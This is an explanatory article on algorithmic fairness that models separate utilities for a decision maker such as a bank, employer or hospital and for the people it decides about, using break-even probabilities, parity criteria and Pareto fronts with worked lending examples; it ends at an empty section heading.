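# Fairness in Algorithmic Decisions with Separate Utilities for Decision Maker and Decision Subject

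## Predictions, decisions and the two parties they affect

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how decisions based on statistical predictions treat the people they concern, and in particular whether they systematically disadvantage some social groups. Lending is the standard example. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank cannot know whether she will repay it, so it uses a statistical model, which estimates a repayment probability of 85% from information such as her income, debts and past repayments. If the bank lends and she repays, it earns $1,000 in interest; if she defaults, it recovers part of the money and loses $4,000. Her own stake is different. A loan she can repay lets her do what she wanted the money for, a default leaves her with debts and a damaged credit record, and a refusal leaves her roughly where she was. Some researchers assign numbers to both stakes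 and look for decision rules that serve the bank and fairness between groups of applicants as well as possible at the same time.

### From a probability to a decision

Employers, universities and hospitals face the same problem when they hire, admit or treat people based on a forecast, and the literature describes it in common terms. The decision maker is the body that decides, and the decision subject is the person it decides about. The decision D equals 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. The outcome Y, which the decision maker would like to know in advance, equals 1 if the person would repay, or perform well in the job, and 0 if not. The success probability p is the probability that Y = 1, given what the decision maker knows about the person. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) defines p as the probability of success among all people with the same recorded features. It therefore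 depends on the data recorded about a person, and a bank with richer data could assign the same person a different p.

A model's probabilities are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the people it assigns an 80% chance of repaying do repay. A model can be calibrated for the whole population but not within groups. Suppose equal numbers of women and men receive a score of 80%, and 90% of those women and 70% of those men repay. The score is right for the two groups combined, but it underestimates the women's chance of repaying and overestimates the men's. A calibrated model can also be uninformative. If 60% of all applicants repay, a model that assigns 60% to everybody is perfectly calibrated but gives the bank no basis for preferring one applicant to another.

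A decision rule turns what the decision maker knows about a person into a grant, a refusal or, if the decision maker is willing to draw lots, a probability of a grant. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone whose estimated repayment probability exceeds a threshold of 80%. For the bank above, this threshold follows from expected utility. Utility measures how good a result is for one party, and expected utility is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The bank gains $1,000 if a loan is repaid and loses $4,000 if it isn't, so its expected utility from lending to the applicant at 85% is 0.85 × 1,000 − 0.15 × 4,000 = 250 dollars. Refusing has a utility of 0, so the bank lends. At 70%, the expected utility of lending is −500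 dollars, so the bank refuses.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, write the general condition for a lender who can also put the money to another use. In words, the lender should grant when

p > (loss on default + profit from the other use) / (interest earned + loss on default).

If the bank has no other use for the money, the threshold is 4,000 / 5,000 = 80%. If it could earn $100 elsewhere, the threshold would be 82%. If the bank instead had no other use for the money but charged $1,500 in interest rather than $1,000, the threshold would fall from 80% to about 73%, even though each applicant's p would be the same.

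### Four rates from one table of counts

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the bank uses its 80% rule for all of them. The counts are invented.

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, granted (D = 1) | 60 | 10 |
| Group A, refused (D = 0) | 20 | 10 |
| Group B, granted (D = 1) | 30 | 6 |
| Group B, refused (D = 0) | 10 | 54 |

A real bank never observes how the people it refused would have behaved, so it has to estimate those rows. Computer scientists call this kind of table a confusion matrix, and most familiar measures of fairness between groups compare rates calculated from it.

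| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | share of all applicants who get a loan, P(D = 1) | 70% | 36% |
| True positive rate | share of would-be repayers who get a loan, P(D = 1 given Y = 1) | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, P(D = 1 given Y = 0) | 50% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | share of borrowers who repay, P(Y = 1 given D = 1) | 86% | 83% |

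Each rate yields a parity criterion, which requires the rate to be the same in both groups. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates, and the bank's rule is far from meeting it. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal true positive rates. The bank's rule meets this criterion exactly, because a person who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group. Hardt and his co-authors preferred equal opportunity partly because even decisions based on perfect predictions violate demographic parity when repayment rates differ. A bank that knew every applicant's Y in advance would lend to 80 people in Group A and 40 in Group B, which would violate demographic parity.

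The criteria also conflict. Suppose the bank cut the false positive rate in Group A to 10%, the same as in Group B, while keeping both true positive rates at 75%. It would then satisfy what Hardt and his co-authors call equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups. In Group A it would now lend to 60 repayers and 2 defaulters, a positive predictive value of 97%, against 83% in Group B. Closing the gap in false positive rates opens a gap in predictive value because would-be repayers make up 80% of Group A and 40% of Group B. Somebody has to choose which criterion to satisfy, since the counts alone don't determine it.

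### Why a prediction is not yet a decision

Many papers discuss "fair predictions", but Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz object that a prediction by itself has no effect on anyone. They argue that discrimination occurs when judges act on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and not merely because the score exists. Fairness is therefore a property of the whole system, including both the prediction and the decision rule. They add that predictions and decisions must be judged differently. One can check a forecast of repayment against what the borrower later did, but no observed fact makes a decision "accurate", so a decision has to be judged by its purpose and consequences.

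Suppose the bank in the invented example keeps the same model and probabilities but lowers its threshold from 80% to 50%. It then approves 24 more borrowers from Group A, of whom 18 repay, and 10 more from Group B, of whom 6 repay. The true positive rate rises to 97.5% in Group A (78 of 80) and 90% in Group B (36 of 40). Equal opportunity held at the 80% threshold but fails at 50%, even though the predictions are identical. Certifying the model as fair on this basis would therefore depend on the bank's interest rate, which affects the threshold.

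Scantamburlo and colleagues separate the role of the "prediction-modeler" from that of the decision maker because different departments or companies often fill them. A modeller who does not know the lender's gains and losses cannot supply a useful yes-or-no forecast and should provide probabilities instead. If the decision maker also cares about fairness between groups, it needs a calibration for each group and the distribution of p within each group, because it cannot otherwise work out how a given threshold would affect each group.

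Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions*, draw the line differently, assigning fairness to the prediction and justice to the rule that allocates the good. They argue that a bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may follow a just principle and still treat women unfairly if its model systematically underestimates their repayment. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since both sides want to keep the two steps separate. But the example raises a serious problem for anyone who evaluates decision rules and takes the probabilities as given, because the error carries over unnoticed into every expected utility computed from them.

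### Accuracy as a stand-in

Developers usually judge a prediction model by its accuracy, the share of its yes-or-no forecasts that turn out right. To maximise accuracy, a modeller forecasts repayment whenever p exceeds 50%. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that a bank lending on those forecasts would grant far too many loans. In the example, moving from the 80% rule to the 50% rule raises accuracy from 77% to 84% but cuts the bank's total profit from $26,000 to $10,000. The 34 additional borrowers all have repayment probabilities below 80%, so the bank expects to lose money on each of them.

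Accuracy counts every error the same, but for this bank, refusing a good borrower forfeits $1,000 and accepting a bad one costs $4,000. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, show that maximising the decision maker's utility reduces to maximising accuracy when the stakes are symmetric, for instance when each correct decision is worth 1 and each mistake 0. Few lenders have symmetric stakes. Even a perfectly calibrated model does not determine the decision until someone assigns a value to each of the four combinations of D and Y.

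Accuracy is also a poor measure of the applicants' welfare. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) explains that treating accuracy as a measure of social welfare means giving each person one unit of utility if the model classifies them correctly and none otherwise, and counting everyone equally. The 54 members of Group B whom the bank correctly refuses would then be as well off as the 30 who get a loan and repay it. The paper gives the example of a school that trains a model to find the students whom extra tuition would help to pass an exit exam. The model's accuracy, however high, does not reflect how much passing would matter to each student or how the benefits are spread across the student body. Accuracy may still be a sensible target for the person who builds the model, but it is a poor one for the person who sets the decision rule.

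### Comparing rules on two scales at once

A decision maker that scores every rule for both its own utility and fairness needs a way to compare pairs of scores. In an invented example with three rules, the fairness score is a single number computed from how applicants in each group fare, and a higher score means a fairer rule.

| Rule | Profit per applicant | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| R | $130 | 3 |
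| S | $100 | 6 |
| T | $90 | 5 |

Rule S beats rule T on both scales, so nobody who cares only about profit and fairness has a reason to choose T. S Pareto-dominates T, meaning that it is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on at least one. Rule R does not dominate T, because R earns more but is less fair. Neither R nor S dominates the other. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no available rule dominates it, and the results of all such rules form the Pareto front. If these three rules are the only ones available, the front consists of the points (130, 3) and (100, 6). Choosing between R and S requires a judgment about whether three points of fairness are worth $30 per applicant. Some fairness scores measure a gap between groups, so smaller values are better and the comparison on that scale is reversed.

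Economists more often apply the same idea to people, calling a state of affairs Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, measured a group's welfare by the number of its members who receive a favourable classification, and proved that tightening a parity constraint can reduce that number in both groups. If the fairness score measures only the gap between the groups, the stricter rule counts as fairer and may still be Pareto-optimal in profit and fairness, even though members of both groups would have reason to prefer the looser rule.

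### Where the approach comes from

Work in 2016 and 2017 treated fairness as a constraint on a classifier. Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how to adjust an existing score to meet equalized odds or equal opportunity at the smallest loss. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) asked which rules for detaining defendants before trial maximise public safety under a parity constraint. Their model contains only the policymaker's utility, which falls by a fixed amount with each detention. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) turned to welfare in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*. They attached a benefit to each combination of true and predicted label and judged a model by the expected utility of a risk-averse person who does not know which of its subjects they will be. Hu and Chen connected classifiers with social welfare in a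 short 2018 paper, *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, and then in the 2019 proof. Hertweck, Baumann, Loi, Viganò and Heitz combined these ideas in a framework first posted in 2022 and revised in 2023. It includes a utility for the decision maker, a table of utilities for the decision subjects, a fairness score derived from that table, and a Pareto front for comparing rules. At the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Montreal, Wilms and Heitz examined what kinds of rule lie on this front, and Gupta and colleagues examined when randomised rules can extend it.

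Much of the work that uses both tables comes from one group of authors around Zurich. Christoph Heitz, of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, co-authored the 2022 framework, both FAccT papers, the article on prediction-modelers, and a companion paper by Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, which derives the usual parity criteria from the decision subjects' utilities. Joachim Baumann, who worked on three of these, wrote a dissertation at the University of Zurich, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), with Heitz among the examiners. Other researchers have also considered both parties' stakes. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) considered both a bank's profit and the effect of its loans on applicants' credit scores. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) gave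 the lender and the borrower separate thresholds on the same probability, so some people could expect to gain from a loan the lender would rather not make. In Chicago, Blandin and Kash (2021) defined outcomes as utilities for both the algorithm and the individual in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*. But the papers that combine two full tables with a Pareto front share authors and modelling assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent groups would be.

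## What each outcome is worth to lender, employer and applicant

A utility matrix is a two-by-two table of what each combination of decision and outcome is worth to one party. The decision maker's matrix has entries u11, u10, u01 and u00, where the first index is the decision D and the second is the outcome Y. For example, u10 is the value to a bank of lending (D = 1) to someone who defaults (Y = 0). The decision subject's matrix has entries v11, v10, v01 and v00, indexed the same way. These eight numbers and the applicant's probability of repaying determine whether the bank would gain on average by lending and whether the applicant would gain on average by borrowing, and often only one of them would.

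### A bank and its applicants

Hertweck and colleagues fill in both matrices for a bank that charges 10% interest and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. For a loan of $10,000, the bank's matrix looks like this.

| Bank (u), in dollars | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan (D = 1) | +1,000 | −10,000 |
| Refusal (D = 0) | 0 | 0 |

The bank in the earlier examples earned the same interest but lost only $4,000 on a default, so it could take more risk. A refusal is worth 0 whatever the applicant would have done, because Hertweck and her co-authors assume that reviewing an application costs almost nothing. They acknowledge that these are assumptions about a hypothetical bank, whereas a real bank would know its own figures. They see the need to supply these figures as a strength of the method because it ties the analysis to its context.

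There are no comparable accounts for the applicant. The paper makes the applicant's utility depend on Y as well as D, because borrowers who default will find it harder to borrow again. It therefore rejects counting only the money each applicant receives, which would give everyone with a loan of the same size the same gain. Instead, it scores each of the four combinations of Y and D from −10 to +10.

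| Applicant (v), in points | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan (D = 1) | +10 | −5 |
| Refusal (D = 0) | −1 | 0 |

Applicants who get the loan and repay it can use the money as they planned, which is worth the maximum of +10. Those who get the loan and default also receive the money but end up in debt, so their outcome is worth −5. Applicants who are refused but would have repaid have to spend time on another application. The paper assumes that another bank will approve it, so the harm is small, at −1. A refusal is worth 0 to applicants who would have defaulted, because it changes little for them and they miss no opportunity, since they could not have repaid.

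The paper leaves out several things that could affect these values. Defaulting on a small loan may do less harm than defaulting on a large one, and a loan may be worth more to a member of a marginalised group than to someone already well off. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless use the same four numbers for all three of their lending datasets, multiplied by ten in one case.

### What the applicant's numbers measure

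Hertweck and her co-authors define the subject's utility as the benefit or harm of receiving a decision, measured by what people desire or, where nobody knows their actual desires, by what they have reasons to desire. The matrix records this utility, not a feeling of satisfaction. An applicant may be delighted to get a loan that will later ruin them, but their utility is still −5 because people have good reason not to want a debt they can't repay. Money is an adequate measure of this utility in some settings, and health is a better one in others.

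The matrix also counts only the change the decision causes. A rich applicant whom the bank refuses gets 0 or −1, and a poor one who repays a loan gets +10 despite remaining poor. When researchers average these numbers separately for women and men, they compare what the bank's decisions do for each group. The averages don't show which group was better off to begin with, unless someone builds that into the entries.

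The bank's utilities are in dollars and the applicant's are in points. Filling in the matrices doesn't require converting between the two units, because the method never adds u to v.

### When a grant is better than a refusal

Take an applicant with success probability p. If the decision maker grants, its expected utility is p·u11 + (1 − p)·u10. If it refuses, its expected utility is p·u01 + (1 − p)·u00. Subtracting the refusal from the grant gives

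expected gain from a grant = p(u11 − u01) + (1 − p)(u10 − u00).

Wilms and Heitz collect the terms that contain p and write the gain as a straight line:

αp + β, where α = u11 − u10 + u00 − u01 and β = u10 − u00.

Here β is the decision maker's gain from granting to someone certain to fail, and it is normally negative. The sum α + β is the gain from granting to someone certain to succeed. The line crosses zero at p = −β/α, the break-even probability.

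For the bank, α = 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 and β = −10,000, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 10,000/11,000, or about 0.909. A loan of any size on the same terms has the same break-even probability, because the interest and the loss change in proportion.

The subject's calculation is identical, with v in place of u. For the applicant, α = 10 + 5 + 0 + 1 = 16 and β = −5, so the break-even probability is 5/16 = 0.3125. The two lines give these expected gains from a loan, compared with a refusal:

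| Success probability p | Gain for the bank | Gain for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −$7,800 | −1.8 |
| 0.60 | −$3,400 | +4.6 |
| 0.85 | −$650 | +8.6 |
| 0.95 | +$450 | +10.2 |

A loan would be bad for both parties if the applicant's chance of repaying is below 0.3125, and good for both if it is above 0.909. Between those values, the applicant can expect to gain from a loan that the bank can expect to lose money on. Most of the conflict between profit and fairness in this example comes from applicants in that range, since a bank that wants to do more for a group has to lend to some of these applicants. The woman with an 85% chance of repaying, who got her loan from the earlier bank, would not get one from this bank.

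The gain of 10.2 in the last row exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because it is the difference between getting a loan and being refused one. A refusal would probably cause this applicant the small harm of −1, which a loan also spares her.

A quicker way to find the break-even probability is to calculate L/(L + G), where L is the loss from granting rather than refusing when the person would fail (u00 − u10) and G is the gain from granting rather than refusing when the person would succeed (u11 − u01). For the bank, L is ten times G, so it needs ten-to-one odds of repayment. For the applicant, L = 5 and G = 11, so a loan is worth having even when default is about twice as likely as repayment.

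### An employer and a hospital

A lender can lose much more on a loan than it can gain. Gupta and colleagues assume the opposite for hiring. Their matrices for a synthetic dataset of job candidates are below, with the employer's value first in each cell.

| Employer (u) / candidate (v) | Would perform well (Y = 1) | Would not (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hire (D = 1) | +50 / +8 | −2.5 / −4 |
| Rejection (D = 0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

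The paper prints the employer's 2.5 without a minus sign, but its utility formula subtracts that entry and its text describes it as a loss. According to the paper, the employer's numbers reflect that a productive employee is worth far more than a hiring mistake costs. The candidate's numbers assume that getting a job improves the candidate's life if they can do it and makes it worse if they can't. The values were also chosen to produce a visible trade-off between the parties, and the paper calls them illustrative.

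For the employer, α = 52.5 and β = −2.5, which gives a break-even probability of 2.5/52.5, or about 0.048. For the candidate, α = 12 and β = −4, which gives 4/12, or about 0.333. In lending, the order of the two thresholds is reversed. If a candidate has a 20% chance of performing well, the employer can expect to gain 8 by hiring them, while the candidate can expect to lose 1.6. A candidate who knew this might decline the offer, but the employer may be the only one with an estimate of p. To improve the average utility of such candidates, the employer would have to hire fewer of them.

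The two thresholds can also coincide. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, a hospital decides which cancer patients should receive a new drug. The drug cures everyone who takes it, but some patients (Y = 0) would develop severe side effects. The paper measures the patients' utility in disability-adjusted life years, a unit of disease burden equal to the loss of one year in full health. Over the following year, a patient who takes the drug loses 0 without side effects and 0.8 with them, while a patient who doesn't take it loses 0.4 from living with the cancer. So α = 0.8 and β = −0.4, and a patient gains from the drug, on average, if the probability of avoiding side effects is above 0.5.

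The hospital, which has to consider costs, also sets its threshold at 0.5. Side effects are more common in a minority group, so fewer of its members receive the drug. To give both groups the drug at the same rate, the hospital might have to treat minority patients whose probability is below 0.5, and these patients could expect to be worse off. This would still count as an improvement under a measure of fairness that counted only treatments.

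### Which numbers are admissible

Wilms and Heitz require that, in the decision maker's matrix, u11 be greater than u01 and u00 be greater than u10. This means that a decision maker who knew a person would succeed would prefer to grant, and one who knew the person would fail would prefer to refuse. These conditions make both L and G positive, so the break-even probability L/(L + G) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

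These conditions predate the fairness literature. Elkan (2001) stated them for cost tables in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and called them "reasonableness" conditions. If only one fails, the decision maker does best by making the same decision about everyone, so there is no reason to predict anything. For example, a bank that would rather refuse even an applicant who is certain to repay should refuse all applicants. If both fail, α is negative and the bank would want to lend only to people who are unlikely to repay, which suggests that the labels are swapped.

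The subject's matrix has no such conditions. The decision maker is interested in Y because knowing Y would settle what it should do, but the subject may want the same decision whether Y is 1 or 0. One matrix that Wilms and Heitz consider gives every subject 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. Then α = 0 and β = 1, so the expected gain from a grant is 1 at every success probability and there is no break-even point. Averaging this matrix over a group gives the group's selection rate. Anyone who uses the selection rate to measure benefit is therefore assuming that a loan is worth as much to a defaulter as to someone who repays.

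At the other extreme, Gupta and colleagues use a matrix for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whom a hospital may put on a ventilator. Survival is worth 100 to the patient with or without the ventilator, death without it is worth −20, and death with it is worth −40. The patient's break-even probability is then exactly 1, so nobody who might die can expect to gain from ventilation. For the hospital, survival is worth 160 and death −30 with ventilation, compared with 40 and −10 without, so its break-even probability is only 0.143. The result for patients is odd, because ventilators are usually meant to make survival more likely. It arises because the calculation uses the same p for both decisions, as if the treatment had no influence on who survives. That assumption is easier to accept in lending, where Y stands for what an applicant would do if they got the loan.

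### Choosing a zero point and a unit

The scale from −10 to +10 is arbitrary. Elkan points out that multiplying every entry of a matrix by the same positive number changes only the unit of account, and adding the same number to every entry changes only the baseline. Neither affects which decision is best. The break-even probability stays the same because an added constant cancels out of both α and β, and a multiplier cancels out of their ratio. When Gupta and colleagues multiply the applicant's numbers by ten to suit a dataset with larger sums of money, the break-even probability becomes 50/160, which is still 0.3125.

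Hertweck and her co-authors use this freedom to set v00 to 0 and v11 to 1 by subtracting v00 from every entry and then dividing by v11 − v00.

| Applicant, rescaled | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan (D = 1) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Refusal (D = 0) | −0.1 | 0 |

The remaining numbers are easier to discuss in this form. The people who set them have to decide how bad it is to default, and how bad it is to be refused a loan one would have repaid, compared with how good a repaid loan is. On these numbers, a default is half as bad as a repaid loan is good, and a mistaken refusal is a tenth as bad. The paper requires only that v11 and v00 differ, but v11 has to be larger, because dividing by a negative difference would reverse all the subject's preferences. The difference could be negative if D = 1 stood for a penalty instead of a grant.

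Rescaling also shows when two matrices are equivalent. Adding 0.4 to each entry for the cancer patients and dividing the result by 0.4 gives treatment a value of 1 without side effects and −1 with them, and no treatment a value of 0. Wilms and Heitz use this matrix in one of their examples and suggest that it could describe a life-saving treatment with severe side effects.

The zero and unit of utility can be chosen freely, so the four entries reduce to two numbers. Elkan notes that, in effect, only one of them matters for choosing the best decision, since the choice depends only on the break-even probability. For the bank, this is also true when it compares whole decision rules. Its expected utility under any rule is what it would get by refusing everybody, plus the gains and losses from the grants it makes. The first part is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

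For the applicants, both numbers matter, because a fairness score compares groups. Suppose 80% of Group A and 40% of Group B would repay, as in the earlier example, and the bank refuses everyone. On the original scale, the average utility is −0.8 in Group A and −0.4 in Group B. Now add 1 to both entries in the repayers' column, making them 11 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Each applicant still breaks even at 5/16, so nobody's preference between a loan and a refusal has changed at any p. But both groups now average 0, so the same rule now counts as treating them equally.

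Elkan found a similar problem in the cost table that came with the German credit data, the dataset Hertweck and colleagues use for their example. In the table, lending to a bad customer costs the bank 5, refusing a good one costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so both refusals must have the same value. A bank that lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each earns 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. A bank that lends to four customers who all repay gains 4. The difference is 8, but the cost table gives totals of 6 and 0, a difference of 6. The break-even probability of repayment is 5/6 either way, which may be why the error is easy to miss.

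To avoid such errors, Elkan recommends counting benefits from a fixed baseline, the decision maker's state just before the decision. The bank's matrix above does this, since both refusals are worth 0. If the applicant's −1 stood for the missed benefit of the loan, it would count that benefit twice, because the +10 already measures it. The −1 is legitimate if it stands for a real loss, such as the time spent on another application. But some would-be defaulters will also apply elsewhere and spend just as much time, so it is not obvious why a refusal should be worth 0 to them.

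### When the groups have different matrices

So far, every applicant has had the same matrix. Wilms and Heitz also allow a separate matrix for each group, and there are good reasons to use one. Gupta and colleagues observe that a refusal may do more harm to a qualified applicant from a disadvantaged group, because such applicants often have fewer alternatives. In one of their experiments, they set the benefit of a repaid loan higher for women than for men. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people differ in what they can do with the same resources.

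Suppose a repaid loan is worth 20 to women and 10 to men, and being refused a loan they would have repaid is worth −1 to both. The bank lends to 50% of the women who would repay and 75% of the men who would repay. The average utility in this group is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 1 = 9.5 for women and 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1 = 7.25 for men, so the women are better off by this measure.

If an analyst rescales each matrix separately, so that a repaid loan is worth 1 in both, the women's average becomes 0.475 and the men's becomes 0.725. The men now appear better off, although nothing about the loans or the borrowers has changed. Dividing the women's numbers by 20 and the men's by 10 removes the difference that the separate matrices were meant to represent. Dividing both by 10 would have preserved that difference, giving 0.95 and 0.725. Shifting each matrix's zero point separately can also hide the fact that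 a refusal hurts one group more.

With two groups there are eight entries. Choosing one zero point and one unit for all of them leaves six free numbers, some of which are especially hard to obtain. A researcher could ask people which gambles on a loan they would accept, and learn that women break even at a probability of 5/26 (about 0.19) and men at 5/16. But rescaling each group's utilities separately doesn't change these probabilities, so the answers can't establish whether a repaid loan is worth twice as much to a woman as to a man. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. Using one matrix for everybody doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that each outcome is worth the same to members of both groups.

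## Why the two utilities trace out a Pareto front

The simplest Pareto front plots the bank's average utility per applicant against the applicants' average utility, without dividing them into groups. It therefore doesn't require deciding whether a loan is worth more to a woman than to a man. With Hertweck and colleagues' two lending matrices, the bank and applicants disagree only when the probability of repayment is between 0.3125 and 0.909. In that range, applicants can expect to gain from a loan that the bank would prefer not to make.

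### The range of disagreement

A rule that refuses people with a 95% chance of repaying cannot lie on the front, because lending to them would raise both average utilities. Nor can a rule that lends to people with a 20% chance, because refusing them would raise both. Rules on the front therefore differ only in how they treat applicants whose chance of repaying is between 31.25% and 90.9%.

A bank that wants to do more for its applicants should start at the top of this range. On a $10,000 loan, lending to an applicant with p = 0.85 costs the bank $650 and gives the applicant 8.6 points, or about $76 per point. Lending to an applicant with p = 0.60 costs $3,400 for 4.6 points, or about $739 per point. As p falls, the bank loses more and the applicant gains less, so each point costs the bank more. Lowering a single cut-off from 0.909 to 0.3125 therefore admits applicants in order of cost per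 point, lowest first, and traces out the whole front. Wilms and Heitz prove a general version of this result, which a later section covers. The employer in the previous section wants to hire people who would be better off without the job, so its cut-off has to rise instead, from 0.048 to 0.333.

If the two break-even probabilities coincide, there is no trade-off, however large the stakes are on either side. The hospital and the cancer patients both break even at 0.5, so treating a patient benefits both or neither. A cut-off of 0.5 maximises both averages, and the front is a single point. For the bank to break even at 0.3125 while still losing the whole loan on a default, it would have to charge 220% interest, and a repaid loan would then hardly be worth +10 to the borrower.

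The trade-off also disappears if nobody's p lies in the range of disagreement, or if the bank has very little money to lend. A bank that can afford loans for only 5% of applicants maximises both averages by picking the people most likely to repay, provided they all have a p above 0.909.

### A worked example

Suppose the applicants' success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, with 1% of applicants in each band one percentage point wide, and everyone asks for a loan of the same size. The bank lends to everyone above a cut-off t. Per applicant and per unit of money lent on a loan, its average utility is

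U(t) = ∫ₜ¹ (1.1p − 1) dp = −0.45 + t − 0.55t².

Applicants who get a loan have an expected utility of 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5. Those who are refused have an expected utility of −p, because refusal costs would-be repayers one point. The average over all applicants is

V(t) = ∫ₜ¹ (15p − 5) dp − ∫₀ᵗ p dp = 2.5 + 5t − 8t².

A different population would require weighting each integrand by the share of applicants at each p. The last column below shows how much profit per applicant the bank gives up, per point, to raise the applicants' average slightly further.

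| Cut-off | Share who get a loan | Bank's utility per unit lent | Bank's utility with $10,000 loans | Applicants' average utility | Price of a further point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 9% | 0.0045 | $45 | 0.43 | $0 |
| 0.88 | 12% | 0.0041 | $41 | 0.70 | $35 |
| 0.818 | 18% | 0 | $0 | 1.24 | $124 |
| 0.3125 | 69% | −0.191 | −$1,912 | 3.28 | no finite price |

At a cutoff of 0.818, the bank's losses on borrowers below 0.909 cancel its earnings on those above. A bank that must at least break even can therefore raise the applicants' average from 0.43 to at most 1.24, which is 28% of the way to their maximum of 3.28. It would need a subsidy to reach the rest of the front. Lowering the cutoff below 0.3125 reduces both the bank's and the applicants' averages. Lending to everyone would give the applicants 2.5 points on average and cost the bank $4,500 per applicant.

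### Why the first concession is cheap

Lowering the cut-off from 0.909 to 0.90 costs the bank 1% of its profit and raises the applicants' average utility by 20%. Lowering it to 0.88 costs 10% of the profit and raises the applicants' average by 62%. This is because the first person the bank adds has a repayment probability of 0.909. At that probability, the bank expects to break even, but the applicant expects to gain about 9.5 points.

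In mathematical terms, the bank's utility curve is flat at its maximum. The formula for U can be rewritten as

U(t) = U(10/11) − 0.55 × (10/11 − t)²,

so the loss grows with the square of the concession. If the bank goes a tenth of the way from its best cut-off to the one where its profit is zero, it loses 1% of its profit. Halfway there, it loses 25%, and the applicants have received 52% of what they would gain by going all the way. The applicants' curve is steep at this end because its own maximum is far away, at 0.3125.

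The first concession costs the bank little in any population with applicants just below its break-even probability, even if probabilities aren't evenly spread. But the bank has to know which applicants those are. Suppose its model overestimates everyone's p by three percentage points. When the bank thinks its cut-off is 0.909, it is really lending down to 0.879 and already losing money on its weakest borrowers. Lowering the nominal cut-off to 0.88 would then cost about three times as much as the table implies.

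### Weights and slopes

Another way to find points on the front is to maximise a weighted sum of the two utilities, U + λV, where λ is the amount of bank utility that one point of the applicants' average utility is worth. If λ is positive, the rule that maximises this sum must be on the front, because any rule that dominated it would have a higher sum.

The bank should then lend to a person whenever (1.1p − 1) + λ(16p − 5) is positive, which means whenever

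p > (1 + 5λ) / (1.1 + 16λ).

The cut-off t is 0.909 when λ = 0 and falls towards 0.3125 as λ grows. At λ = 0.0035, it is 0.88. When the bank lends to one more person at that cut-off, the bank loses 1 − 1.1t and the applicant gains 16t − 5. With the bank's utility on the vertical axis, the slope of the front is therefore −(1 − 1.1t)/(16t − 5), or −0.0035. The slope's magnitude equals λ because, at the best cut-off, the last borrower's gain multiplied by λ exactly offsets the bank's loss.

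For loans of $10,000, a weight of 0.0035 amounts to $35 per point, the price in the table. A bank that chooses a cut-off of 0.88 therefore acts as if one point of average applicant utility were worth $35 per applicant to it. The front can be drawn without an exchange rate, but choosing a point on it implies one. The slope at a given cut-off doesn't depend on how many applicants are near it, because their number scales the bank's loss and the applicants' gain by the same factor. A different population would therefore have a different front but the same price at 0.88.

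Economists use the same relation elsewhere. In *Designing Markets for Screening* (2026), an institution weighs a seller's profit against consumers' surplus, and the weight on profit equals the surplus that consumers lose for each extra unit of profit along the front. The paper also warns that weighted sums can miss efficient points. Suppose a lender can choose only among three rules:

| Rule | Profit per applicant | Applicants' average utility |
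|---|---|---|
| K | $100 | 0 |
| L | $50 | 4 |
| M | $0 | 10 |

No rule dominates another, so all three are on the front. But L beats K in a weighted sum only if a point is worth more than $12.50, and it beats M only if a point is worth less than $8.33, so no weight selects L. If the lender could choose at random, using K with 60% probability and M with 40%, it would average $60 and 4 points, which dominates L. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proves that when all such mixtures are available, a rule is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum. The front is then concave, so each additional point of welfare costs at least as much profit as the last.

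### Two studies of profit and welfare

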